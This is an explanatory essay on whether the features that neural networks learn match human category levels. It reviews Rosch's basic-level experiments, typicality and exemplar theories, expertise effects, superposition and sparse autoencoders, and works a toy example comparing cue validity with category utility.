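# Do learned network features match the levels of human concept hierarchies?

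## Category levels in people and features in networks

In a concept hierarchy, narrow categories fall inside broad ones. Every beagle is a dog, and every dog is an animal. People can name the same creature at any of these levels but mostly choose the middle one, so they usually call a beagle a "dog". Artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day chatbots and image recognisers, also learn to group inputs, but their developers do not specify the internal groupings. Training adjusts a network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and can produce groupings that make the output more accurate. These may be as broad as "animal" or as narrow as "beagle", or they may cut across human categories. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, want to know which, because looking for the concept "dog" in a model assumes that the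 model has a grouping at that level.

### Levels, prototypes and typicality

The standard terms come from *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, by the psychologists Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976). A category is a number of objects that people consider equivalent, usually with a name. A taxonomy relates categories by inclusion. Each category below the top level lies entirely within one broader category, which also includes other things. All beagles are dogs, for example, but so are all poodles. The more a category includes, the higher its level of abstraction. Rosch and colleagues distinguished a superordinate level (furniture), a basic level (chair) and a subordinate level (kitchen chair), and ran twelve experiments to show that the basic level has a special place in human thought.

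Animal, dog and beagle fit the same three levels, much as animal, dog and poodle do in a later essay, *Conceptual Organization*, though the fit is slightly imperfect. Rosch and colleagues left "animal" out of their materials because English speakers often use it to mean "mammal", and *Principles of Categorization* (Rosch, 1978) gives a longer sequence: collie, dog, mammal, animal, living thing. Some human concepts don't belong in a taxonomy. The 1976 experiments also left out "food", which cuts across many other categories. "Pet" does too, since it includes beagles and goldfish but excludes wolves. A network with an internal unit for pets would have a human concept with no place in the taxonomy.

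Members of a category also differ in how well they represent it. English speakers will say that a penguin is technically a bird, but would not say this of a robin. Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge a thing to be. The prototype is the category's central tendency, and less typical members lie further from it. Rosch called the prototype of a natural category "a convenient grammatical fiction" and warned against picturing it as one particular bird stored in the head. Experimenters have only typicality ratings, on which people agree closely even for categories whose boundaries they dispute. Psychologists disagree about what produces the ratings. The exemplar view holds that a person stores individual examples and no central tendency, and *Conceptual Organization* reports that experiments tend to favour it. Researchers can compare people's ratings with a model's whichever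 view is right.

### Neurons, activations and features

Each layer of a neural network receives a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. A common one, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The numbers that a network computes for a given input are its activations, and each hidden unit, which produces one of those numbers, is a neuron. In language models, "neuron" usually has a narrower meaning. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the hidden units of the MLP layers, the blocks that transform the activations at each word separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason for this restriction. In those blocks, the non-linear function acts on each unit separately, which makes the individual units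 special. No such function acts on the individual positions in a word embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a word, so one could mix all the positions together, undo the mixing in the next layer's weights, and have a model that behaves identically.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. This is hard to define precisely, and the definition affects whether features match human concepts. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, so a blend of cat and car is as good a feature as cat, and there is nothing in particular to match. The second counts only concepts that people can understand, so every feature matches a human concept by definition. They resisted this one because a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, may well represent chemical properties that nobody yet understands. They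 preferred the third, which counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular. A network of one size might also dedicate a neuron to dogs, and a network of another size might dedicate one to each breed, and the third definition gives no way to choose between these levels.

Most interpretability researchers treat a feature as a direction. The activations of a layer with 512 neurons are 512 numbers, or a point in 512-dimensional space, and a feature moves that point in a particular direction when it is present. If two features are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activations are $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two directions. A feature with a neuron to itself is the special case in which the direction runs along one axis. The best-known evidence for features as directions comes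 from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

### Why neurons seemed to mix concepts

Some neurons correspond to single features, such as the curve detectors reliably found in image networks. Many others respond to several unrelated features, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages web browsers send) and Korean text, a mix that no human taxonomy treats as a single category.

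The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the pigeonhole principle then rules out a separate neuron for each feature, and gives the example of three colours represented in two dimensions by directions 120 degrees apart. A red patch reads 1 along the red direction and −½ along the green and the blue, and a ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. Red and green together read ½ each, which is weaker but still correct, but all three together cancel to zero and the information is lost. The arrangement therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and few occur together. Spaces with many dimensions also have room for far more features than a plane does, because the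 number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $n$, even though only $n$ directions can be mutually perpendicular.

Elhage and colleagues showed that this arrangement can arise in training without being built in. They trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five in a pentagon. The network was tiny and its data artificial, and they called it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks.

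Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for A alone, the network predicts A's word perfectly and assigns equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for A or B, the network always splits its prediction equally between two words, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If A and B are beagle and poodle, and C and D are trout and salmon, this second neuron is a dog neuron. But a neuron that pairs beagle with trout gives the same loss, so if real networks tend to group related features, the reason must be something this example omits, such as the many other words that beagles and poodles both make likely.

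By late 2026 researchers were disputing the case for superposition. In October Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for Inception v1, and blamed the messy late layers on flaws in the architecture and on weak tools. Cammarata found that, in versions retrained with later improvements, a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has neurons for specific cars. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as the main alternative, the sparse autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, though a neuron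 could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) responded to Cammarata with measurements on 23 open models, which showed that larger models within a family need a smaller share of their neurons, but a greater number for each word, to keep their predictions nearly unchanged.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is real, reading a model takes a tool that can recover more directions than there are neurons. The usual one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list of numbers $\mathbf{f}$, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ from that list:

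$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

Here $W_e$ and $W_d$ are matrices of weights, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are constant offsets. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the original model's activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. The rebuilt vector is thus a weighted sum of dictionary directions (plus the offset), with $\mathbf{f}$ supplying the weights. Bricken and colleagues train encoder and decoder together to make the following quantity, averaged over all the activation vectors in the training data, as small as possible:

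$$\text{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i} f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of $\mathbf{f}$, which the ReLU keeps from being negative, so any active entry raises the loss. $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. They also hold every column of the dictionary at length one, because otherwise training could shrink $\mathbf{f}$ and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. For a layer of 512 neurons, they trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 units on 8 billion activation vectors. In such a dictionary, a sentence about a beagle might activate a unit for dogs, a unit for hunting and a few others, while thousands stay at zero.

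Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers often prefer this word because "feature" has several meanings. A latent is a product of the SAE's training and may not correspond to anything the model itself represents. SAEs also miss a good deal of what the model represents. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

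Training optimizes only for accurate reconstruction from sparse activations, not for matching a taxonomy, and researchers choose the dictionary size and the value of $\lambda$. When one latent covers dogs and another covers beagles, the general latent is the parent and the specific one is the child. A larger dictionary may replace one latent for cats with several for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats (feature splitting). A child may also take over cases on which its parent then fails to fire (feature absorption).

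### Five senses of "match"

The claim that a network matches human levels can mean at least five things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The naming level, the level of the word a model uses to describe something, is the easiest to observe. Given a picture of a beagle, a model may answer "animal", "dog" or "beagle". Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) had two open models describe 28,250 pictures in as few words as possible for *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*. The basic-level name appeared in 60 per cent of one model's answers and 52 per cent of the other's.

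A model captures graded membership if it treats some members of a category as better examples than others, and they are the same ones people consider better. A model could correctly classify robins and penguins as birds but still treat them as equally good examples. According to *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), earlier studies found only a moderate correlation between human and model judgments, and they focused on basic-level members of superordinate categories, such as chairs as examples of furniture, rather than on more specific cases, such as beagles as examples of dogs.

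Besides a model's answers, researchers can examine the distances between its representations. These distances follow the taxonomy if "beagle" is closer to "poodle" than to "trout", and closer to "trout" than to "chair". Researchers can also examine coverage, the range of cases that make a single neuron or latent fire. A unit that fires for all dogs and nothing else is at the basic level. One that fires only for beagles is below that level, and one that fires for both dogs and wheelbarrows doesn't match any category in the taxonomy.

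The remaining sense concerns generalisation, or how far a trained behaviour spreads. Suppose developers train a model to add a warning whenever a user asks about giving chocolate to a beagle. The model might then warn only about beagles, or also about poodles, or also about cats. The relevant level is the level of the category that the new behaviour covers. Developers can find it by testing the model on new cases, regardless of what its internal units look like.

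A model can match human categories in one of these senses and fail in another. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychological studies of the 1970s. They clustered the items using embeddings from more than 40 language models, with as many clusters as the human data have categories. They scored agreement with the human categories on a measure that is 0 at chance and 1 for identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.45 on their input embeddings and about 0.55 at their best layers. Yet for most models, typicality scores computed from the input embeddings correlated with human ratings at less than 0.2. The embeddings therefore group items roughly as people do, but the typicality order within a group has little relation to the human one. The clusters test only one division into categories, not how categories nest. Input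 embeddings also carry no context, so a model might do better if asked directly about typicality.

The level at which a model names things can also differ from the level its units cover. A model could say "dog" for every dog without having a dog unit, if each of fifty breed units raised the probability of the word. A model with a clean dog unit could still learn the chocolate warning through its beagle unit and never extend it to poodles. The naming level can also shift while the weights stay fixed. Both of Sawyer and colleagues' models used basic-level names less often when prompted to answer as experts. People also change how specifically they name things depending on context. In Rosch's example, the word "chair" doesn't help a customer who has to choose among the chairs in a furniture store.

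## Experiments on people: the basic level and its exceptions

Researchers who compare networks with people usually borrow their categories, ratings or methods from psychology, so it matters how psychologists identified the human levels. The main evidence is still the twelve experiments by Rosch and colleagues, who started from the idea that certain attributes tend to occur together. For example, creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur are. One level of a taxonomy should then capture these groups of attributes best, because broader categories would combine things with little in common and narrower ones would separate things that share almost everything. Rosch and colleagues expressed this as cue validity, a measure of how well attributes predict a category.

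### How Rosch and colleagues found the basic level

The first experiments used nine taxonomies: musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing, furniture, vehicles, trees, fish and birds. Each had one superordinate name, three names at the supposed basic level and six subordinate names, for 90 in all. Two hundred psychology students each received nine names from a single level and wrote down every attribute they could think of. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. In a second experiment, 200 students described the muscle movements they make when using each object. A movement counted if at least four students described the same body part doing the same thing at the same point in the sequence.

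| Taxonomy | Shared attributes: superordinate | basic | subordinate | Shared movements: superordinate | basic | subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 3 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Clothing | 3 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Vehicle | 4 | 8.7 | 11.2 | 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |
| Fish (predicted levels) | 6 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 17 | 13.0 | 17.0 |

Students agreed on three attributes of furniture, an average of nine for tables, lamps and chairs, and only about one more for narrower categories such as kitchen chairs and floor lamps. The number of shared movements rises more steeply between furniture and chairs, because people have no general way of using furniture. The only movement students shared for furniture was scanning with the eyes, while for a chair they described turning, bending the knees, touching the seat and releasing their weight. The basic level is the broadest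 level at which things still have a lot in common, and below it the numbers rise much less.

Attribute lists depend on language, so the next two experiments used outlines. Rosch and colleagues traced photographs of clothing, vehicles, animals and furniture, scaled the tracings to the same size and laid one over another. In 15 of 16 comparisons, things of the same basic kind (two shirts) overlapped more than things that shared only a superordinate (a shirt and a shoe). They then averaged pairs of outlines and asked students what each resulting drawing showed. When both outlines came from the same basic category, students chose the right superordinate for 27 of the 32 drawings and gave the right basic name for 25. When the outlines came from different basic categories, such as a chair and a bed, students chose the right superordinate for only 11 of 32. Guessing would have given four, but students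 did no better than guessing once the analysis left out drawings in which a student had recognised one of the original objects. Chairs therefore seem to have an average shape that furniture as a whole lacks.

The level of a name also affects how quickly people recognise things. Students heard a name, saw a photograph half a second later, and pressed a key to show whether the name fitted. When it did, they took 535 milliseconds on average for basic names, 591 for superordinate names and 659 for subordinate names. In another task they only had to decide whether two photographs were identical. Hearing the basic name first cut their time from 601 to 554 milliseconds, but hearing the superordinate name did not help. Rosch and colleagues took this to mean that people can form a mental image of a chair but not of furniture.

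When students named pictures, they wrote the basic name in 1,595 of 1,618 cases, or about 99 per cent. They did so even when the pack contained two pictures from every basic category, so that "chair", for example, applied to two pictures. In a separate check, students from the same classes knew nearly all the subordinate names for artefacts and all the superordinate names. Children also did best at the basic level. Three-year-olds saw three pictures and picked the two that were "the same kind of thing". They were right 99 per cent of the time when the answer was a basic pair, such as two cats, but only 55 per cent of the time when it was two different animals. Vocabulary can't fully explain their success with basic pairs, because they correctly named only 65 per cent of them.

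These results agree closely, but the choice of materials made agreement likely. An item entered the first study only if all five judges gave it the same single superordinate and at least two of the same subordinates. The experiments therefore show that tidy taxonomies have a basic level, but they provide much weaker evidence about how much of a person's knowledge fits such taxonomies.

### Why tree, fish and bird behaved as basic

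Three of the nine taxonomies contradicted the prediction. Students treated tree, fish and bird as basic, whereas Rosch and colleagues had expected maple, trout and eagle. That expectation followed the anthropologist Brent Berlin's finding that people in traditional societies name plants and animals mainly at the level of the genus, such as oak or maple. The students agreed on 11 attributes for birds, and moving down to cardinals, eagles and sparrows added fewer than four. Moving from vehicles to cars, buses and trucks more than doubled the number of agreed attributes.

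One possible explanation is that tree genera don't have distinct sets of attributes. Across all species, oaks and maples overlap in tree shape, leaf shape and seed type. Berlin replied that the inhabitants of one region meet only a few species of each genus, and these are easier to tell apart. English also has many single-word names for kinds of bird and fish but none comparable for kinds of hammer or shirt, which suggests that English speakers once routinely distinguished kinds of bird and fish. Rosch and colleagues concluded that living things probably have two possible basic levels, and that city students didn't know enough to use the lower one.

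English speakers treat "dog" as basic and rarely use the word "mammal", so the basic level for mammals is one step lower than it is for birds. Rosch and colleagues suggested that this is because people in their culture know more about mammals. Because the basic level does not sit at a fixed depth in a zoological tree, a network test that counts the same number of steps down from "animal" on every branch would compare levels that people treat differently.

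The revision also affects the naming result, because the figure of 99 per cent depends on counting "fish" as the basic name for a picture of a trout. Under the original prediction, about a third of the students' answers would have counted as superordinate.

### Typical members and stored examples

Shared attributes also explain much of what makes a member typical. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, took 20 members from each of six superordinate categories and had 400 students list attributes for them. They gave each attribute a score equal to the number of members that had it, then added up the scores of each member's attributes. If $A(x)$ is the set of attributes of item $x$, and $n_a$ is the number of the 20 members that have attribute $a$, then

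$$\text{family resemblance}(x) = \sum_{a \in A(x)} n_a$$

A car gets 15 points for having an attribute that 15 of the 20 vehicles share, and one point for an attribute that no other vehicle has. Other students had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of the category. The two rankings correlated strongly, from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

Four categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 members, and two had none. But the five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical, which included skates and an elevator, shared two. Rosch and Mervis suggested that people insist all vehicles must have something in common, even when they can't say what, because they are thinking of typical ones like cars and trucks.

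Typicality also varies within basic categories. When students rated the typicality of photographs of cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, their ratings correlated with family resemblance at 0.69 to 0.94. In a related study, people judged the similarity of every pair of items in a category, and a scaling program used the judgments to place the items in a space. Items with higher family resemblance lay closer to the centre, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95. Researchers can look for the same pattern in a network's activations. To test whether shared attributes produce typicality, Rosch and Mervis also built artificial categories of letter strings. People learned the strings with more family resemblance more easily and rated them as more typical.

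None of this requires people to store a prototype. Medin and Schaffer gave the exemplar account a precise form in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978), in which people classify a new case by its total similarity to the ones they remember. With two categories $A$ and $B$, the probability of putting $x$ in $A$ is

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s(x,a)}{\sum_{a \in A} s(x,a) + \sum_{b \in B} s(x,b)}$$

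where $s(x,a)$ is the similarity between $x$ and a remembered case $a$. It starts at one and shrinks by a multiplying factor for every attribute on which the two differ, so a few very close matches can outweigh many loose ones. A robin is a typical bird on this account because it closely resembles many remembered birds.

Medin and Schaffer designed categories for which the prototype and exemplar accounts make different predictions. Each figure had four attributes with two values, written here as 1 or 0. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The most common value of every attribute in A is 1, so its prototype is 1111, and 1110 is closer to the prototype than 1010 is. If people compare figures with a prototype, they should find 1110 easier to learn. But 1010 is one attribute away from two other members of A and from no member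 of B, whereas 1110 is one attribute away from one other member of A and two of B. People learned 1010 more easily, as the exemplar account predicts. A network could likewise reproduce human typicality ratings without any single unit or direction that represents the category as a whole.

People are unsure whether some atypical items belong to a category at all. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students judged 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" in two separate sessions. They agreed that chairs are furniture and that cucumbers are not. On middling cases such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions, so for these cases there is no settled human answer to score a network against.

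### Experts and atypical members

One participant in the 1976 experiments was a former aeroplane mechanic, who listed far more attributes of aeroplanes than the other students and pictured the planes from underneath. This led Rosch and colleagues to suspect that expertise can change the basic level. In *Object Categories and Expertise*, Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested this idea with twelve dog experts and twelve birdwatchers in each experiment, all with at least ten years' experience. No one was an expert on both animals, so each group also served as novices for the other group's animal.

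Outside their own field, birdwatchers and dog experts listed many more new attributes for the basic category than for its subordinates, as the 1976 students had. Within their field, they listed almost as many new attributes for a robin or a beagle as for a bird or a dog. Birdwatchers gave the subordinate name for 74 per cent of bird pictures and dog experts gave it for 40 per cent of dog pictures, compared with 21 per cent for pictures outside their own field. Birdwatchers took 616 milliseconds to confirm that a picture showed a bird and 635 to confirm that it showed, say, a robin, a gap of 19 milliseconds. For dogs, the gap was 93 milliseconds, with 638 at the basic level and 731 at the subordinate level.

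The difference between the two groups suggests that what people do with a category matters, as well as how much they know about it. Birdwatchers spend their time identifying species, while dog experts mostly work with one or two breeds, training, grooming and breeding them. Only one of the dog experts had worked directly with the breeds in the naming test.

Tanaka and Taylor nevertheless declined to say that the experts had acquired a new basic level. The basic level can be defined as the broadest level at which things look alike, or as the level people find easiest to use. These are the same level for novices but can differ for experts, and dogs still look alike to a dog expert. Tanaka and Philibert (2022), in *The Expertise of Perception*, later described the change as a downward shift in recognition. Such shifts don't always require expertise. *Familiarity effects on categorization levels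 of faces and objects* (2009) reports that detailed knowledge of a particular individual can move the default level from the basic category to the individual. People were also slower and less accurate at placing familiar things in their basic and superordinate categories.

For living things, the basic level also depends on the test. In *Expertise Effects on the Biological Basic Level*, Proffitt had tree experts, birdwatchers and undergraduates try to spot obscured pictures after hearing names at different levels. The results for artefacts largely matched those of Rosch and colleagues, but for plants and animals no level met the criteria for being basic.

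Atypical members depart from the pattern even for novices. Rosch and colleagues had predicted that people would recognise a penguin as a penguin before they recognised it as a bird. Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn (1984) and Murphy and Brownell (1985) confirmed the general point, and Tanaka and Taylor recount that people verify "penguin" faster than "bird". Murphy and Brownell's explanation was that people use a category most easily when it is both informative and distinct from its alternatives. "Robin" and "penguin" are both informative, but robins look much like other small birds, while penguins look like little else. The same explanation covers experts, who know what sets a robin apart. It also means that people can first recognise different members of the same category at different levels.

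### Which category people recognise first

Experiments with very brief pictures suggest that people recognise an object's superordinate category before its basic-level one, contrary to Rosch and colleagues' proposal that people recognise the basic level first and infer the superordinate from it. In *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations* (2009), Macé and colleagues flashed photographs of natural scenes and had people respond as fast as possible whenever they saw a target. People took 40 to 65 milliseconds longer to detect a bird or a dog than to detect an animal of any kind. The difference disappeared when the non-target pictures contained no animals, so much of the extra time was evidently spent telling one animal from another.

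The choice of alternatives also affects the older result. In the 1976 speed test, every false name came from a different superordinate category, so a student who had to confirm "chair" never had to rule out "table". This made the basic-level judgment easier, but it can't fully explain the basic-level advantage. Tanaka and Taylor used harder alternatives, such as the word "dog" with a picture of a bird, and novices were still faster at the basic level than at the superordinate. Their pictures stayed on the screen until people answered, so a rough impression of an animal may come first, and the basic category may become easier to confirm once people have had time to look.

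Separate levels may also not be needed to explain the timing. In *The effects of sensorimotor and linguistic information on the basic-level advantage*, van Hoef, Connell and Lynott (2023) used ratings of how strongly people experience things through each sense and through actions with each part of the body to calculate how much the experience of one concept, such as dog, overlaps with that of another, such as animal. In four preregistered experiments, this overlap predicted people's speed and accuracy at least as well as a division into three levels did. If this explanation is right, "basic" and "superordinate" are convenient names for regions of a continuous scale, and people could show a basic-level advantage without anything like a mental taxonomy.

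### Naming and inference in different cultures

Expertise might also explain why Berlin's results differed from those of the Californian students. Tanaka and Taylor cite fieldwork from the 1970s among the Tzeltal Maya of Mexico, who identify common plants at the level of oak rather than tree. Their children also learn such names before the broader ones. On this view, most people in a farming society are experts on plants by American standards.

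Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, looked for the same difference in the inferences people draw. They told American students, for example, that all trout have a certain enzyme and asked how likely it was that all fish have it. They put similar questions about diseases to the Itzaj Maya of Guatemala, who farm and hunt in the rainforest. They defined the favoured level for inference as the broadest one to which people still confidently extended a property. If expertise decides the favoured level, it should be tree or fish for the students and oak or trout for the Maya.

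Both groups favoured oak and trout. The students were willing to generalise from one kind of oak to all oaks but much less willing from oaks to trees, although they could probably say little about what oaks have in common. Coley and colleagues explained this as a difference between knowledge and expectation. A phrase such as "red oak" shows that a red oak is a kind of oak, and the separate word "oak" leads people to expect that oaks share hidden properties. Atran, Estin and colleagues (1997), in *Generic Species and Basic Levels*, found the same favoured level among the Itzaj and people raised in Michigan. They argued that people everywhere assume each such species has an inner essence that causes its appearance and behaviour. They found only secondary differences between the cultures.

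The comparison has weaknesses. The Maya group in *Does rank have its privilege?* (Coley, Medin and Atran, 1997) consisted of 15 people aged between 54 and 80. The response formats also differed, since the students rated likelihood from 1 to 9, while the Maya said whether all or some other members would catch the disease. Still, neither problem obviously explains why students would favour a lower level for inference than for naming. That gap is the most important finding here for the question of whether networks match people, because we cannot infer how far someone will extend a new fact about a tree from the level at which they name it.

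### When categories fail to nest

Inclusion in a taxonomy must be transitive, so if beagles are dogs and dogs are animals, beagles must be animals. People don't always follow this rule. In *A Demonstration of Intransitivity in Natural Categories* (1982), Hampton showed that people agree that chairs are furniture and that a car seat is a kind of chair, but deny that a car seat is furniture. This is a mistake if "is a kind of" means strict inclusion, but it makes sense if people judge by resemblance, because a car seat can resemble a chair in some ways while a chair resembles other furniture in different ways. If a network's furniture unit did not respond to car seats, it would match people's judgments, but a test that assumed strict inclusion would count this as an error.

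In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), Murphy and Medin objected to resemblance itself as an explanation, because any two things have an unlimited number of attributes in common. Plums and lawnmowers, for example, both weigh less than a tonne and exist on Earth. Murphy and Medin argued that people's theories about the world determine which attributes count. In one of their examples, a guest jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed. Onlookers may categorise the guest as drunk because that would explain the behaviour, even though few people would list "jumps into pools" as an attribute of drunk people.

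This affects how to read the attribute lists, because students who wrote "legs" and "seat" for a chair and left out "weighs less than a tonne" had already chosen what was relevant. Rosch and colleagues partly accepted this. They described the structure of the world as it appears to someone who can perceive and use it, and they allowed that people may ignore or exaggerate correlations between attributes. But they held that knowledge cannot create correlations where there are none. The disagreement is over whether these correlations are enough to hold a category together, or whether some categories depend on an explanation that the correlations don't contain. A network that had learned only the correlations might reproduce the categories dog and chair very well but still fail on the example of the guest in the pool.

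### What a network would have to reproduce

A unit for dogs and another for chairs would be weak evidence that a network has human levels, since a network with units at every level would have those too. A stronger test would be whether the network shows the same pattern as students, with a large gain in shared properties from furniture to chair and a small one from chair to kitchen chair. The gains should become small below "dog" for mammals but below "bird" for birds, and penguins should stand apart from other birds. If the network also generalises as American students do, it should call an oak a "tree" but extend a new fact about red oaks to other oaks much more readily than to all trees.

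Researchers also have to choose which people to use as the standard. Most of the classic data come from American psychology students in the 1970s, who knew little about trees and fish. A language model's training text includes writing by botanists, anglers and birdwatchers, so a model that treats "trout" as basic may differ from the students because it matches the experts.

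## Theories of why one level is favoured

Psychologists have mostly explained people's preference for the middle level by which attributes occur together in the world and how often. If they are right, the same statistics in training data should push a network towards that level too, even without category labels.

A toy example with eight equally common kinds of thing makes the rival explanations easier to compare. The kinds are beagles, poodles, Siamese cats, Persian cats, kitchen chairs, armchairs, desk lamps and floor lamps. They form four basic categories (dog, cat, chair, lamp) and two superordinate ones (animal, furniture). Each superordinate category has one attribute that nothing outside it has, each basic category has three, and each kind has one. There are therefore 22 attributes in all, and every kind has five. A beagle has one attribute that it shares with all the other animals,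 three that it shares only with poodles, and one of its own.

### Cue validity

Rosch and colleagues proposed that the basic level is the level with the highest cue validity. The validity of an attribute $f$ as a cue to a category $c$ is $P(c \mid f)$, the probability that a thing with the attribute belongs to the category. Barking is a good cue to dogs because few other animals bark.

If cue validity is a true probability, though, it can never favour a middle level. Every dog is an animal, so anything that barks is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a dog. The same holds for every other attribute, so the broadest category always has at least as high a cue validity as the categories inside it. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, credit this objection to Murphy (1982), but Rosch and colleagues had already conceded the point in a footnote.

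They got round this by defining the cue validity of a whole category as a sum, which can exceed one, over the attributes that all or most of its members have. In the toy world, the middle level then scores highest. "Animal" has one such attribute, a perfect cue, and scores 1. "Dog" scores 3 for its own attributes plus ½ for the animal attribute, since half the things with that attribute are dogs, for a total of 3.5. "Beagle" scores ¼ for the animal attribute, 3 × ½ for the dog attributes and 1 for its own, for a total of 2.75. But the middle level wins only because the sum leaves out attributes that only some members have. If those are included, "animal" gains the three attributes of dogs, the three of cats and one from each of its four kinds. All of these are perfect cues to animals, so its score rises to 11, against 5.5 for "dog". The result therefore depends on a cut-off that the theory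 does not explain.

### Category utility

The reverse probability, $P(f \mid c)$, is called category validity. It is the probability that a member of the category has the attribute, and it has the opposite problem because it tends to favour narrow categories. For example, a robin is more likely to fly than a bird in general, because some birds, such as penguins, cannot fly. In 1983 Jones proposed a measure called collocation, which is the product of the two probabilities. Corter and Gluck objected that a trade-off between them does not have to be a product.

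Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, started from what categories are for. Suppose someone has to guess whether an unseen thing has attribute $f$. In experiments on guessing, people tend to match probabilities, so that if 60 per cent of things have the attribute, they guess "yes" about 60 per cent of the time. Such a guesser says "yes" with probability $P(f)$, and the thing has the attribute with probability $P(f)$, so the chance of correctly guessing that it is there is $P(f)^2$. If the guesser learns that the thing belongs to $c$, this chance becomes $P(f \mid c)^2$. The news that something belongs to $c$ comes only as often as members of $c$ do. Weighting by that frequency and adding up over all attributes gives category utility:

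$$CU(c) = P(c)\sum_{f}\big[P(f \mid c)^2 - P(f)^2\big]$$

Knowing an item's category doesn't help someone predict an attribute that every item has. In Corter and Gluck's example, knowing that a newspaper is a tabloid helps someone predict that it has a picture on the front page, but not that it uses black ink, because all the newspapers use black ink.

In the toy world, two attributes have a base rate of ½, twelve have a base rate of ¼ and eight have a base rate of ⅛. The squares of these base rates add up to 1.375. A dog certainly has the animal attribute and the three dog attributes, and has the beagle attribute or the poodle attribute with probability ½ each. The squares for "dog" therefore add up to 4 + 2 × ¼ = 4.5. The same steps give the other two levels:

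$$CU(\text{animal}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2.75 - 1.375) \approx 0.69$$
$$CU(\text{dog}) = \tfrac{1}{4}(4.5 - 1.375) \approx 0.78$$
$$CU(\text{beagle}) = \tfrac{1}{8}(5 - 1.375) \approx 0.45$$

Going from "animal" to "dog" halves how often the category applies but more than doubles the information it gives the guesser, from 1.375 to 3.125. Going from "dog" to "beagle" halves the frequency again but raises the information only to 3.625.

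| Measure, summed over attributes | Animal | Dog | Beagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue validity, all attributes | 11 | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| Cue validity, only attributes every member has | 1 | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| Category validity | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Collocation | 5 | 4.5 | 2.75 |
| Category utility | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

The middle level loses its lead much more easily to the superordinate level than to the subordinate level. A second attribute for each superordinate category is enough to put the superordinate level ahead, by 0.94 to 0.91. The subordinate level moves ahead only if every kind has more than 22 distinguishing attributes.

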